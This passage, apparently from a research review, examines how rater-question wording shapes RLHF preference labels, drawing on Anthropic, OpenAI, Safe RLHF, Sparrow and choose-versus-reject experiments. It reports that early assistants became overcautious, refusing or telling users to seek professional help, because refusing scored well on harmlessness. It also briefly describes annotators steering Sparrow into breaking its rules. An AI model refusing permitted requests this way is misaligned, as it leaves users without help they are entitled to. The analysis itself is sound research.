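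The researchers then tested how far the two kinds of label conflict. They trained preference models, their term for reward models, each on 42,000 comparisons, and varied the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. In the harmlessness data, the response that workers picked as more harmful counted as the worse one. Models trained on only one kind of label did significantly worse than chance on the other.

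A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time. To do worse, it has to pick the wrong response systematically, which happens if training on helpfulness teaches it to favor full answers and full answers to dangerous requests count as worse in the harmlessness test. Training on a mixture of both kinds of label largely solved the problem, especially for large models.

The result shows that the two datasets conflict, but not how much of the conflict comes from the rating question. The requests also differed, because workers asked for ordinary advice in the helpfulness task and tried to elicit harmful responses in the red-teaming task. Isolating the effect of the question would require raters to answer both versions about the same responses.

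The way Anthropic measured harmlessness also seems to have affected its assistants. Several early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on harmlessness just by declining to answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

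The red-teaming instructions made this worse. Since workers always continued with the more harmful response, conversations deteriorated, and the data contained little guidance on what a *good* reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers pick the best response in future. (Whether picking the more harmful response is equivalent to rejecting the less harmful one is a separate question.)

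For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept the word "harmless" but told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless responses to evasive ones. The researchers suspect that this lowered the scores of an assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless, and raised those of one trained only to be helpful. They don't present this as a tested result, but it is plausible, because an assistant that has learned to avoid sensitive subjects will score higher if evasion counts as harmless than if it doesn't.

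Anthropic's early definitions still matter because researchers keep reusing the labels. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), for instance, uses HH-RLHF, the public version of this data, to train a newer model.

### Different priorities for training and testing

OpenAI's raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together, so the company had to tell them which to prioritize. Raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding what the model should refuse, which depends on the application, and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

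This makes it harder to interpret a gap between training and test results. Suppose the change in priorities reverses which response raters prefer in 10% of pairs. A reward model that reproduced every training label would match only 90% of labels collected under the test instructions. Someone who saw only the 90% figure might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to learn from its training data.

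The lock request might not be one of the reversed pairs. The evaluation guideline made an exception for responses that were much more helpful and only slightly more harmful, so A could win under either set of priorities. The exception didn't cover medical advice. A detailed answer to a question about doubling the dose of a prescription drug might therefore win in training and lose in the evaluation.

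The change in priorities probably had little effect on OpenAI's main result. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, 85% of the time. Only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content, so reversals on such prompts could not account for that lead. If anything, the result is more convincing because raters preferred InstructGPT under instructions that differed from the ones used to train it. The mismatch matters more for results on risky requests alone, but it can also affect ordinary prompts, since an answer to any question may look helpful and be false.

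OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", a question it used early in the project, because they had to guess too much about how somebody might use the output. It replaced this with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. These require less guessing but can miss harms that nobody listed. Neither response to the lock request would clearly count as harmful under any of the three questions above.

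### Asking about each property separately

Raters don't have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness if they judge the two separately. For *Safe RLHF*, researchers at Peking University had crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

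In one example from the project, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A refusal that mentions the legal risks is the less harmful response, but a well-organized answer counts as more helpful. Anthropic's longer instructions, which asked for polite refusals, would probably have favored the refusal on both criteria. A developer who combined the two projects' helpfulness labels would therefore be mixing two somewhat different definitions of helpfulness.

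The safe-or-unsafe label sets the point where "unsafe" begins, which comparisons can't do because they determine only the differences between scores. The researchers used both kinds of label to train a second model to score harm. It learned which response was more harmful from the comparisons, and it learned to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below from the safety labels.

Crowdworkers agreed with one another more when they judged the two properties separately. They also agreed more with the researchers, who checked 10% of the labels. The researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall preferences. One would expect this if people often see the same strengths and risks in a response but weigh them differently.

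The effect on trained models is harder to determine. In *Safe RLHF*, training on overall preferences made a model considerably more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than did the method with separate labels. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison with PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from three versions of a small language model called Alpaca. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting version.

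| Starting model | Helpfulness: overall labels | Helpfulness: separate labels | Harmlessness: overall labels | Harmlessness: separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels gave better results in every case, by 3 to 6 points for helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points for harmlessness. But the researchers also changed the training method. They used ordinary RLHF for the overall labels, and for the separate labels they used a method that maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, adjusting the weight on harm during training.

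*Safe RLHF* also tested seven fixed weights for combining the separate helpfulness and harm scores, and none worked as well as the adjustable weight. At least part of the gain in the table may therefore come from the algorithm. But the algorithm needs separate labels, because the balance between two properties can't be adjusted after raters have merged them into one choice. Researchers continue to use separate labels for this reason. *GD²PO* (2026), a study of how to train on conflicting scores, uses separate helpfulness and safety reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

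A separate question about safety still needs a definition of "safe". *CourtGuard* (2026), a system for checking AI outputs against a written policy, applied a different rubric to PKU-SafeRLHF and reversed some of its labels. Most of the reversed labels were for borderline responses that gave relevant facts in a neutral tone without openly encouraging harm. Under the new rubric, such facts counted as possible help for someone with bad intentions.

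### Asking about one rule at a time

Sparrow's developers divided the criteria further. In one task, they told annotators that Sparrow sometimes broke a particular rule, such as "Do not make assumptions about the user, only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue." Annotators had to choose a suitable topic, hold a reasonable conversation, try to steer Sparrow into breaking the rule, and then report whether they had succeeded.

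If Sparrow breaks a rule, the developers know which one, and they can rewrite one rule without relabeling data for the others. But annotators given this narrow task know what the developers are looking for and report on their own success, so they may be too ready to see a violation. The task also doesn't capture the difference when two responses both follow a rule but one is much better.

The developers therefore collected ordinary preferences in a separate task. Annotators first judged whether each response was plausible and, if it cited evidence, whether the evidence supported it. They then picked the response they preferred. The earlier questions may have made them pay more attention to evidence when they chose. That would be useful if the developers wanted a chatbot that gives well-supported answers, but it would bias a measure of what people prefer unprompted.

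*Safe RLHF* provides indirect evidence that yes-or-no judgments aren't enough for training. The researchers tried measuring harm with the output of a safety classifier, an approach they trace to the Sparrow work. Training then reduced harm much less than it did with their usual harm model, which had also learned from comparisons. This comparison doesn't test whether asking about individual rules works better than asking about safety in general.

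### How much the principles leave to raters

Even a long list of principles leaves some decisions to the rater. If a user has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, but "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call raters' freedom to decide which response is better "alignment discretion". In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, they measured how often raters face such decisions in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF.

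They borrowed 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project called Collective Constitutional AI. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference. The principles were in *conflict* if they favored different responses, in *consensus* if at least one favored a response and none favored the other, and in *indifference* if none favored either response.

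The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When they were in consensus, annotators sometimes picked the other response anyway. This happened for 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate depended on the question:

| Question asked about PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | Labels that went against a consensus |
|---|---|
| Overall preference | 14.4% |
| More helpful | 20.0% |
| Safer | 14.0% |

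These figures are useful because the questions were about the same dataset of response pairs, unlike Anthropic's two tasks. Asking about helpfulness instead of safety raised disagreement with the principles by 6 points, which is not surprising because many of the principles are about avoiding harm.

Buyl and colleagues call labels that go against a consensus "arbitrary", which is too strong. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had told its crowdworkers to use their own judgment. GPT-4o's reading of the principles may also be wrong. When asked directly which response was better, GPT-4o almost never went against its own consensus, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for 9.3% of the HH-RLHF pairs and DeepSeek-V3 for 15.6%. Some of the human disagreement is probably also about what the principles mean, and the researchers acknowledge that applying even one principle can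 require discretion.

They also used the conflicts to estimate which principles annotators prioritized. For each pair of principles that implied different choices, they counted how often the human label matched each one, then converted the counts into ratings, as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. In HH-RLHF, the highest-rated principles were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were near the bottom, though no principle won every time.

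The crowdworkers had been asked which response was more harmful, so they had little reason to reward helpfulness or free speech, and their choices don't show that they cared little about either. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators also gave an overall preference, the order of principles changed with the question. The order based on overall preferences differed from the one based on helpfulness for 25.6% of pairs of principles, and from the one based on safety for 32.1%. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators leaned toward helpfulness when they had to balance the two. The evidence is weak, though, because each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

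Reward models trained on HH-RLHF reproduced most of the annotators' order of priorities, reversing 14% to 21% of pairs of principles. Two language models trained with those reward models reversed 44% and 71%, but both had differed from the annotators almost as much before training. The researchers also tested these models by asking which response was better, while RLHF had trained them to write responses, so the test may not show much about whether their writing had changed.

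Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. Judges work within a system of precedent and review that lets others correct their decisions. A preference label usually records only the choice, so the researchers recommend that datasets include the reasons for difficult decisions. For the lock request, a note such as "assumes the user is a burglar" would show that a rater picked A because of B's tone, not because they considered the instructions safe.

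### Rater guidelines in 2025 and 2026

AI companies seldom publish the guidelines their raters currently use, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks. Leaked documents can show what companies ask raters to do, but not whether a given instruction changes the labels.

Documents that journalists obtained in 2025 show that contractors for Google and Meta had to find, and in some cases rewrite, "preachy" responses. The guidelines for one Google project, run through Scale AI's freelance platform Outlier, defined a preachy response as one that urges users to change their views, assumes they have bad intentions, judges them or pushes an opinion they didn't ask for. The sample replies to avoid included one that objected to the comparison when a user asked whether it was worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich.

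Under that definition, response B to the lock request would be preachy because it suggests that the user may be breaking into someone else's home. A third response could refuse without the accusation: "I can't explain how to pick a lock, but a locksmith can usually open the door without damaging it." If a guideline treats tone and refusal separately, raters can penalize the accusation without also rewarding the instructions.

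Another document, written in July 2024 and made public in 2025, set safety rules for contractors working for Surge AI, a data-labeling company. It covered medical advice, sexual content, violence and hate speech. Instructions about length are harder to find in recent material. One of the clearer public examples is still the instruction against rambling and repetition in OpenAI's 2022 guideline.

On political topics, the best public evidence comes from documents on how models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against behavior guidelines published by AI developers, which include statements about presenting varied political opinions, avoiding political manipulation and not being judgmental when refusing. OpenAI's models tended to follow the statements on varied opinions and judgmental refusals better than Anthropic's, although Anthropic's followed the guidelines best overall.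 The developers may give raters different or more detailed instructions, so these statements are only a rough guide to what raters see.

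## Changing only the question in a preference-learning experiment

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed the rating question to test whether the right one would bring people's choices closer to what a learning algorithm assumes about them. Participants compared short paths that a delivery vehicle took across a grid.

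The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability, but it doesn't specify what the scores measure, so the algorithm has to assume a meaning for them. A rater could judge a path by what happened along the way or by how good the driver's decisions were.

### Two ways to score a path

The *partial return* of a path segment is the sum of the rewards for the moves in it:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n

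*Regret* is how far the segment falls short of the best possible play. If every move has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the highest total reward a player could still collect from a given position. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and every mistake increases the regret.

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal and there are no coins on the direct routes, so the best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40.

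| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Three moves, two coins | Three moves toward the goal |
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Distance from the goal at the end | 11 moves | 7 moves |
| Best total from there | 50 − 11 = 39 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (−1 + 39) = 2 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

Segment 1 has the better partial return and segment 2 has the lower regret. Putting each measure into the Bradley–Terry formula gives opposite predictions about how often people will pick segment 1:

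- By partial return: 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88
- By regret: 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will misinterpret their choices. From the 12% of people who picked segment 1, it calculates a score gap of ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2. That would mean segment 1 earned 2 points less than segment 2, but it actually earned 2 points more. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm makes this error, treating a measure of how good each move was as the reward for making it.

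Developers have written instructions to suit one of these assumptions before. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early RLHF project, contractors compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened, to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and to ignore how the player had gotten into its situation. These instructions come close to describing partial return in plain language.

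People seem to lean toward regret even when no one steers them toward it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which shares all four of the newer study's authors, found that regret predicted human choices better than partial return. It also called regret the model researchers would choose for people to follow, and suggested using the interface to nudge people toward it.

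### Three questions

Participants in the newer study first learned the game by driving the vehicle around practice maps. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the game. Brick roads and roadblocks carried additional penalties. Because everyone had learned the same point values, the researchers could work out which path each scoring rule favored, which isn't possible in an ordinary labeling project, where nobody knows the rater's reward function.

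They then randomly assigned people to one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the control.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judging by partial return.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judging by regret.

The researchers had proposed several wordings and voted on which would steer people best. One of the losing options was "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

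Each participant compared 50 pairs of paths, and the three groups saw the same pairs. Each group had only nine people. The team couldn't find a tenth person for the decision-making question who passed the comprehension checks, and searching for longer risked a change in the pool of available participants. The checks excluded 33 of the 60 people who took part.

The question about immediate outcomes had a small effect. People chose the path with the higher partial return 65.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. Regret predicted 68.7% of choices in that group and 69.9% in the control group. The paper's summary table lists this as a nonsignificant change in the intended direction, but the figures in its appendix show a slight fall. One reason for the lack of a significant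 effect may be that people already judged largely by regret when asked which path they preferred.

Even the significant result is fragile, because the test treated all the answers as independent although each person gave about 48 of them. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin of error would be about 12 points, more than the 10-point shift. This figure is rough, and matching the pairs across groups would narrow the margin somewhat.

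The team also learned the point values from random subsets of each group's answers, then checked how well a vehicle would do if it planned its route using those values. Both new questions led to near-perfect driving more often than the control question did. This is puzzling for the decision-making question, since it hadn't made people's choices fit regret significantly better. Splitting the same nine people's answers many times also can't show whether another nine people would produce the same result.

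### Good decisions with bad luck

In the first experiment, every move had a predictable result. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a randomly chosen tunnel elsewhere on the map. Entering a tunnel was a good decision when the vehicle was far from its destination, since it might save many moves, but a bad decision when the vehicle was close.

Random results require a more general definition of regret. For each move,

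regret = V(position) − Q(position, move)

where Q is the average total reward after making that move and playing perfectly from then on. Regret is the sum over all the moves in a segment. A driver who sensibly enters a tunnel has no regret, even if the vehicle comes out farther away.

A third measure, *change in expected return*, does count luck:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

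Without randomness, this is just regret with the sign reversed. With tunnels, a lucky exit raises it and an unlucky one lowers it.

Three groups of ten people each answered a different question. The control and decision-making questions were the same as before. The new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up.

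Neither new question significantly moved choices toward its target. Regret predicted fewer choices with the decision-making question (61.2%) than with the control (65.9%). The "start with" question was meant to encourage people to count luck, but it instead significantly shifted their choices toward regret by a measure based on the predicted probabilities. The words "start with" may have made people imagine choosing a path before knowing where the tunnel would lead, though the experiment didn't test this. Because there were several questions and scoring rules to compare, the result could also be due to chance.

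### Showing the score or teaching the rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two stronger methods. In one experiment, they displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. They asked about 40 people per group the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Showing these numbers requires knowing the reward function in advance, so the researchers present the method as a proof of concept.

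In the other, they trained ten people per group to calculate one of the measures, gave them feedback on practice pairs, and warned them against the rival rule. For example, they told people learning partial return not to pick a path because the vehicle looked likely to score more later. In a further experiment, they repeated the training, then had people rate paths in an unfamiliar game about a spaceship.

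The table shows how often the path favored by the target measure was the one people chose.

| Method | Target | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the measure | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the measure | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
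| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the same game, displaying the measure and training people each had a larger effect than changing the question. But the training experiment also changed the question, so its effect can't be attributed to training alone. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while trained participants were asked which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score". The trained participants had just learned to calculate that score, so they were not really being asked for a preference.

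Each group's choices fit its own target measure best. The researchers argue that this counts against another explanation, that the training simply taught people the point values better, because that should have made their choices fit both measures better.

Although the labels followed the algorithm's assumption more closely after partial-return training, the algorithm often failed to learn point values that produced good driving. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one path reached the destination early. If both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move adds 6 to each total and leaves the gap unchanged, so the algorithm can't determine whether a move loses a point or earns one. If moves earn points, the vehicle can keep gaining points by never arriving. Results improved after the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons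 that included early arrivals.

### From the grid to language models

The three questions have different meanings, so the experiment doesn't show a framing effect. The 10-point shift shows that some people noticed they were being asked a different question. The shift may be surprisingly small, given that participants knew exactly what each outcome was worth.

The distinction between regret and partial return also disappears in the most common kind of language-model comparison. Raters usually compare two single responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm treats the task as finished after the response. No reward remains to be collected, so V(end) is 0 for both responses, and regret is V(start) minus the partial return. V(start) is the same for both, so the response with the higher partial return always has the lower regret. The researchers expect their approach to be more useful for training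 language models on longer tasks, where an early step can look unproductive and still be the right one. For instance, a rater might see a programming assistant spend ten minutes reading files and have to decide whether that was wasted time or good preparation.

The study tested changes to the question alone on 57 people in total, using grid games with known point values, so it offers little direct evidence about questions such as "Which response is more helpful?"

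### Better measurement or a different preference?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are trying to change how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. That fairly describes the grid experiments, since someone who picks segment 1 when judging outcomes and segment 2 when judging decisions is applying the same point values to two questions. An algorithm can learn from either answer if it correctly assumes which question the person was answering. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of answer because they carry different information. In their example, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

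The argument is weaker when nobody has given raters a list of point values. A rater may prefer the slower of two routes because they dislike risk, and the researchers acknowledge that their models leave out risk aversion. Training that rater to pick the higher expected score would make the labels fit the algorithm better, but only by removing the rater's dislike of risk from the labels. A close fit would then no longer be evidence that the algorithm's assumption describes people's preferences.

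Even the grid results show signs of this. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People in the partial return group had changed their choices to follow a rule they often disagreed with.

When raters construct their preferences while answering, Ghafouri and colleagues describe alignment as aiming at a moving target, partly formed by the act of asking. They also warn that training harder on answers shaped by the wording only fits a model more closely to measurement error. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research and falls short of that field's standards for checking that a question measures the intended construct. By those standards, a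 question can fit the algorithm's assumptions and still not be valid. Booth also co-wrote the steering study.

Whether steering is acceptable also depends on why the developer is asking annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. They may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide *evidence* about some fact, or, as representatives of the public, have the *authority* to help decide how a system should behave. Training annotators to follow a rule is acceptable in the first role, since they are only standing in for the designers. In the second, it can help if the rule clarifies which fact is in question, but not if it dictates the answer. In the third, it defeats the purpose, because the designers would be dictating the decisions that annotators are supposed to make on the public's behalf.

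The wording of the question can change the annotator's role. Coyne notes that a request for a plain preference can be read as an invitation to exercise authority. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" is closer to a request for evidence, since it has a correct answer in a game with known points. A developer who switches from asking for a preference to asking this question may get more usable labels, but can no longer claim that the labels record what people want.

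Changing what raters believe about the system can also steer their preferences. The regret model assumes that the system acts optimally after the segment ends, which may be a bad assumption. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice only if the driver is skilled. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. One group watched a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, and another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pair with a faster option and a more cautious one.

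People who had seen the crash leaned more toward caution. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), although neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. This evidence is firmer than the grid experiment's evidence about questions, because each group had 46 people and the researchers compared one average per person. However, they used only the answers that people reported being extremely confident in.

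Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the demonstrations represent how the system really behaves. A developer who shows raters an unfiltered sample of the system's driving gives them facts and lets them choose, but hiding the crashes biases the labels toward a preferred result. The videos in their own experiment wouldn't count as calibration, because the researchers chose one good drive and one disastrous one to make people's beliefs diverge.

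## Choosing the better response and rejecting the worse one

Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is better, but they could just as easily ask which is worse. If ties aren't allowed, the share of one group picking A as better and the share of another group picking it as worse should add up to 100%:

share choosing A + share rejecting A = 100%

Suppose one group is asked which of two options to choose and another is asked which to reject. If the percentages naming the same option add up to clearly more or less than 100%, that is a framing effect. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1990s about when this happens. Most of their evidence comes from questions about parents, vacations and lotteries rather than AI responses.

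### An option that people both choose and reject

Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, had 170 people imagine serving on the jury in a custody case. Parent A had an average income, average health, average working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, an extremely active social life and a lot of work-related travel. One group decided which parent should get custody, and 64% chose B. The other decided which parent to deny custody, and 55% chose B, so the two shares add up to 119%, when they would total 100% if the wording made no difference.

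Shafir called options like B *enriched*, because they have more good and more bad features, and options like A *impoverished*. The enriched option's total was above 100% in all eight problems in the study, ranging from 110% to 125%.

Shafir's explanation was *compatibility*, meaning that merits count more when people choose and faults count more when they reject. Suppose B has merits worth 6 points and faults worth 5, while A has merits worth 1 point and no faults, so each is worth 1 point overall. If choosing multiplies merits by 1.2 and faults by 0.8, B scores 3.2 and A scores 1.2, so people choose B. If rejecting swaps the multipliers, B scores −1.2 and A scores 0.8, so people reject B.

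Opposite adjectives can have a similar effect. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, describe a 1999 experiment in which 61% of people judged Ronald Reagan more confident than John Major, a former British prime minister, and 71% judged Reagan more *insecure*. The participants were American and knew more about Reagan, so they could more easily think of examples of either trait in him. Raters might similarly find more reasons to call a long response helpful and more reasons to call it harmful.

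### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) gave the custody problem to 7,901 people. The enriched parent was awarded custody by 45.5% and denied it by 47.6%, a total of 93%. The effect was small and in the opposite direction from Shafir's.

Shafir objected that the project had always listed the parents in the same order. If the average parent came first, a few careless participants could explain the result. Suppose 7% of people in each group picked the first parent whatever the question, and everyone else answered consistently. The total for the second parent would then be 93%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the same habit would distort preference labels if one model's responses always appeared first.

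In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people on Mechanical Turk, varying the order. Each person either chose an option in all eight problems or rejected one in all eight. The table shows the total for the enriched option.

| Problem | 1993 | 2021 | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents in a custody case | 119% | 101.8% | No clear effect |
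| Vacation spots | 115% | 95.8% | No clear effect |
| College courses | 110% | 95.1% | No clear effect |
| Two lotteries, first version | 125% | 113.0% | Replicated |
| Two lotteries, second version | 117% | 118.6% | Replicated |
| Ice cream flavors | 117% | 103.3% | No clear effect |
| Election candidates | 113% | 80.2% | Reversed |
| Three lotteries | 117% | 89.9% | Reversed |

The average effect was almost exactly zero (d = −0.01), compared with 0.32 in 1993. Here d is a standardized measure of effect size, and 0.2 usually counts as small.

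One of the two reversals is doubtful. In the problem with three lotteries, people in the reject group gave up two of them, one at a time. The shares rejecting each lottery should therefore add up to 200%, but the published shares add up to 100%. They may count only the first rejection, or they may give each lottery's share of all rejections. Either way, the share choosing a lottery plus the share rejecting it shouldn't be compared with 100%. Without that problem, there are still only two clear replications out of seven.

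Shafir and Cheek argued that the custody problem had failed because people no longer judged the parents' features as they once did. In two surveys, with 172 and 164 people, participants rated features of a parent from −5 to 5. Several that had been neutral in the original study, such as average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child, were now clearly positive. Work-related travel, originally negative, was neutral in a 2017 survey and negative again in 2022, perhaps because of the pandemic.

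The researchers then wrote two new versions of the problem. In the first, the average parent had only features that people rated close to neutral, while the enriched parent had three strongly positive features and two negative ones. Among the 552 participants, 71% of those awarding custody and 57% of those denying it picked the enriched parent, a total of 128%. The second version kept the enriched parent's original features and changed the average parent's. With 564 participants, the total was 119%, the same as in 1993.

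The replication team replied in 2025 that they had reported no *consistent* support for the effect, which is different from reporting no support at all. They also argued that nobody can know which findings depend on when the study was run until someone repeats the study unchanged, and that critics tend to look for problems with the materials only after a replication fails.

The new custody results are good evidence that the effect exists, since the researchers registered their plans in advance and used much larger samples than the original study. But they also designed the descriptions of the two parents to produce the effect. Nobody designs pairs of AI responses that way, so the 2021 results may be a better guide to how often the effect appears in options that weren't designed to produce it.

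### A rival explanation

In an experiment published in 1995, the psychologist Yoav Ganzach found the opposite of Shafir's result, with people favoring the enriched option more when rejecting than when choosing. Douglas Wedell noticed in 1997 that Ganzach's enriched options were less attractive than the alternatives, while Shafir's were generally more attractive. Wedell proposed that people see a bigger difference between two options when they choose, because they feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection. This effect, called *accentuation*, gives the more attractive option an advantage when people choose, whether or not it is enriched.

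Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, favors a simpler version, in which rejecting is harder and so produces more mistakes. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and everyone answers "Which is better?" accurately. If a fifth of those asked "Which is worse?" answer at random, the share rejecting A is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

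The total is then 104% for A and 96% for B, even though nobody gave extra weight to merits or faults. The effect would be the same if one person in ten misread "worse" as "better".

Mistakes could also explain part of the lottery result. According to Ganzach, the enriched lottery offered a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $5, while the other offered a 20% chance of winning $50. The enriched lottery is worth $58 on average and the other $10. In 2021, fewer than a fifth of the people asked to choose a lottery passed up the enriched one in either version, but about a third of those asked to reject a lottery gave it up. Some may have worried about losing $5, but others may have misread the question. Ganzach suspects that Mechanical Turk workers put in less effort than the Princeton students in Shafir's study.

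Chen's Purdue University dissertation, *Selection Versus Rejection*, also reports experiments that fit accentuation better than compatibility. If people make more mistakes when rejecting because it takes more effort, time pressure might have changed the effect, but it didn't.

Both explanations predict a total above 100% for an enriched option that most people like. Researchers can tell them apart with an enriched option that most people dislike, for which compatibility still predicts a total above 100% but accentuation predicts one below. Ganzach writes that Shafir's problems can't provide this test because the enriched option was always the more attractive one, but the election problem is an exception. In 1993, 21% voted for the enriched candidate and 92% rejected that candidate, so the total of 113% supports compatibility. In 2021, the figures were 9.3% and 70.9%, and the total of 80.2%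 supports accentuation.

The rest of the 2021 data also tends to support accentuation. In six of the seven two-option problems, the more popular option had a total above 100%, though often only slightly.

Accentuation doesn't easily explain the 128% total in the new custody problem, though. If 71% of people prefer the enriched parent, about 29% should deny that parent custody. Random answers could raise this to 50% at most, for a total of 121%, but 57% denied custody. Accentuation can weaken a preference when people reject, but it shouldn't normally reverse it. Shafir and Cheek think compatibility, accentuation and simple errors all contribute, which seems to fit the evidence better than any one of them alone.

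### A rich response and a bland one

The two explanations have different consequences for preference labels. Suppose a user asks how to persuade a landlord to lower the rent. Response A includes a script for the conversation and advice on finding comparable rents, but makes one false claim about tenants' rights. Response B gives three sentences of correct, obvious advice.

The invented figures below show how many raters in each group of 100 might pick A. The first row assumes most raters value A's detail, and the second assumes most care more about its error.

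| | Pick A as better | Pick A as worse, under compatibility | Pick A as worse, under accentuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters prefer A | 64 | 52 (total 116%) | 42 (total 106%) |
| Most raters prefer B | 30 | 80 (total 110%) | 62 (total 92%) |

In the first row, annotators asked which response is better prefer A by 64 to 36, a score gap of ln(64/36), or 0.58. If compatibility holds, annotators asked which is worse favor B by 52 to 48, and the gap changes to −0.08. If this happened across many pairs, a model trained on labels from the "worse" question would learn to give blander answers.

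Under accentuation, A would still win by 58 to 42, with a gap of 0.32, but the labels would be noisier. The majority would be only 8 points above half instead of 14, so a project would need about three times as many raters to detect it with the same confidence.

In the second row, the majority prefers B under either question, whichever explanation is right. A project that keeps only majority labels would therefore get the same label from both questions, but a reward model trained on every label would learn a different gap between the two responses' scores depending on which question was asked.

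Developers rely on the 100% rule whenever they reverse a label. For example, Anthropic's red-teaming workers picked the more harmful of two responses. Treating the other response as their preference assumes that they would have picked it if asked which was less harmful.

### Reward models and the worst thing ever

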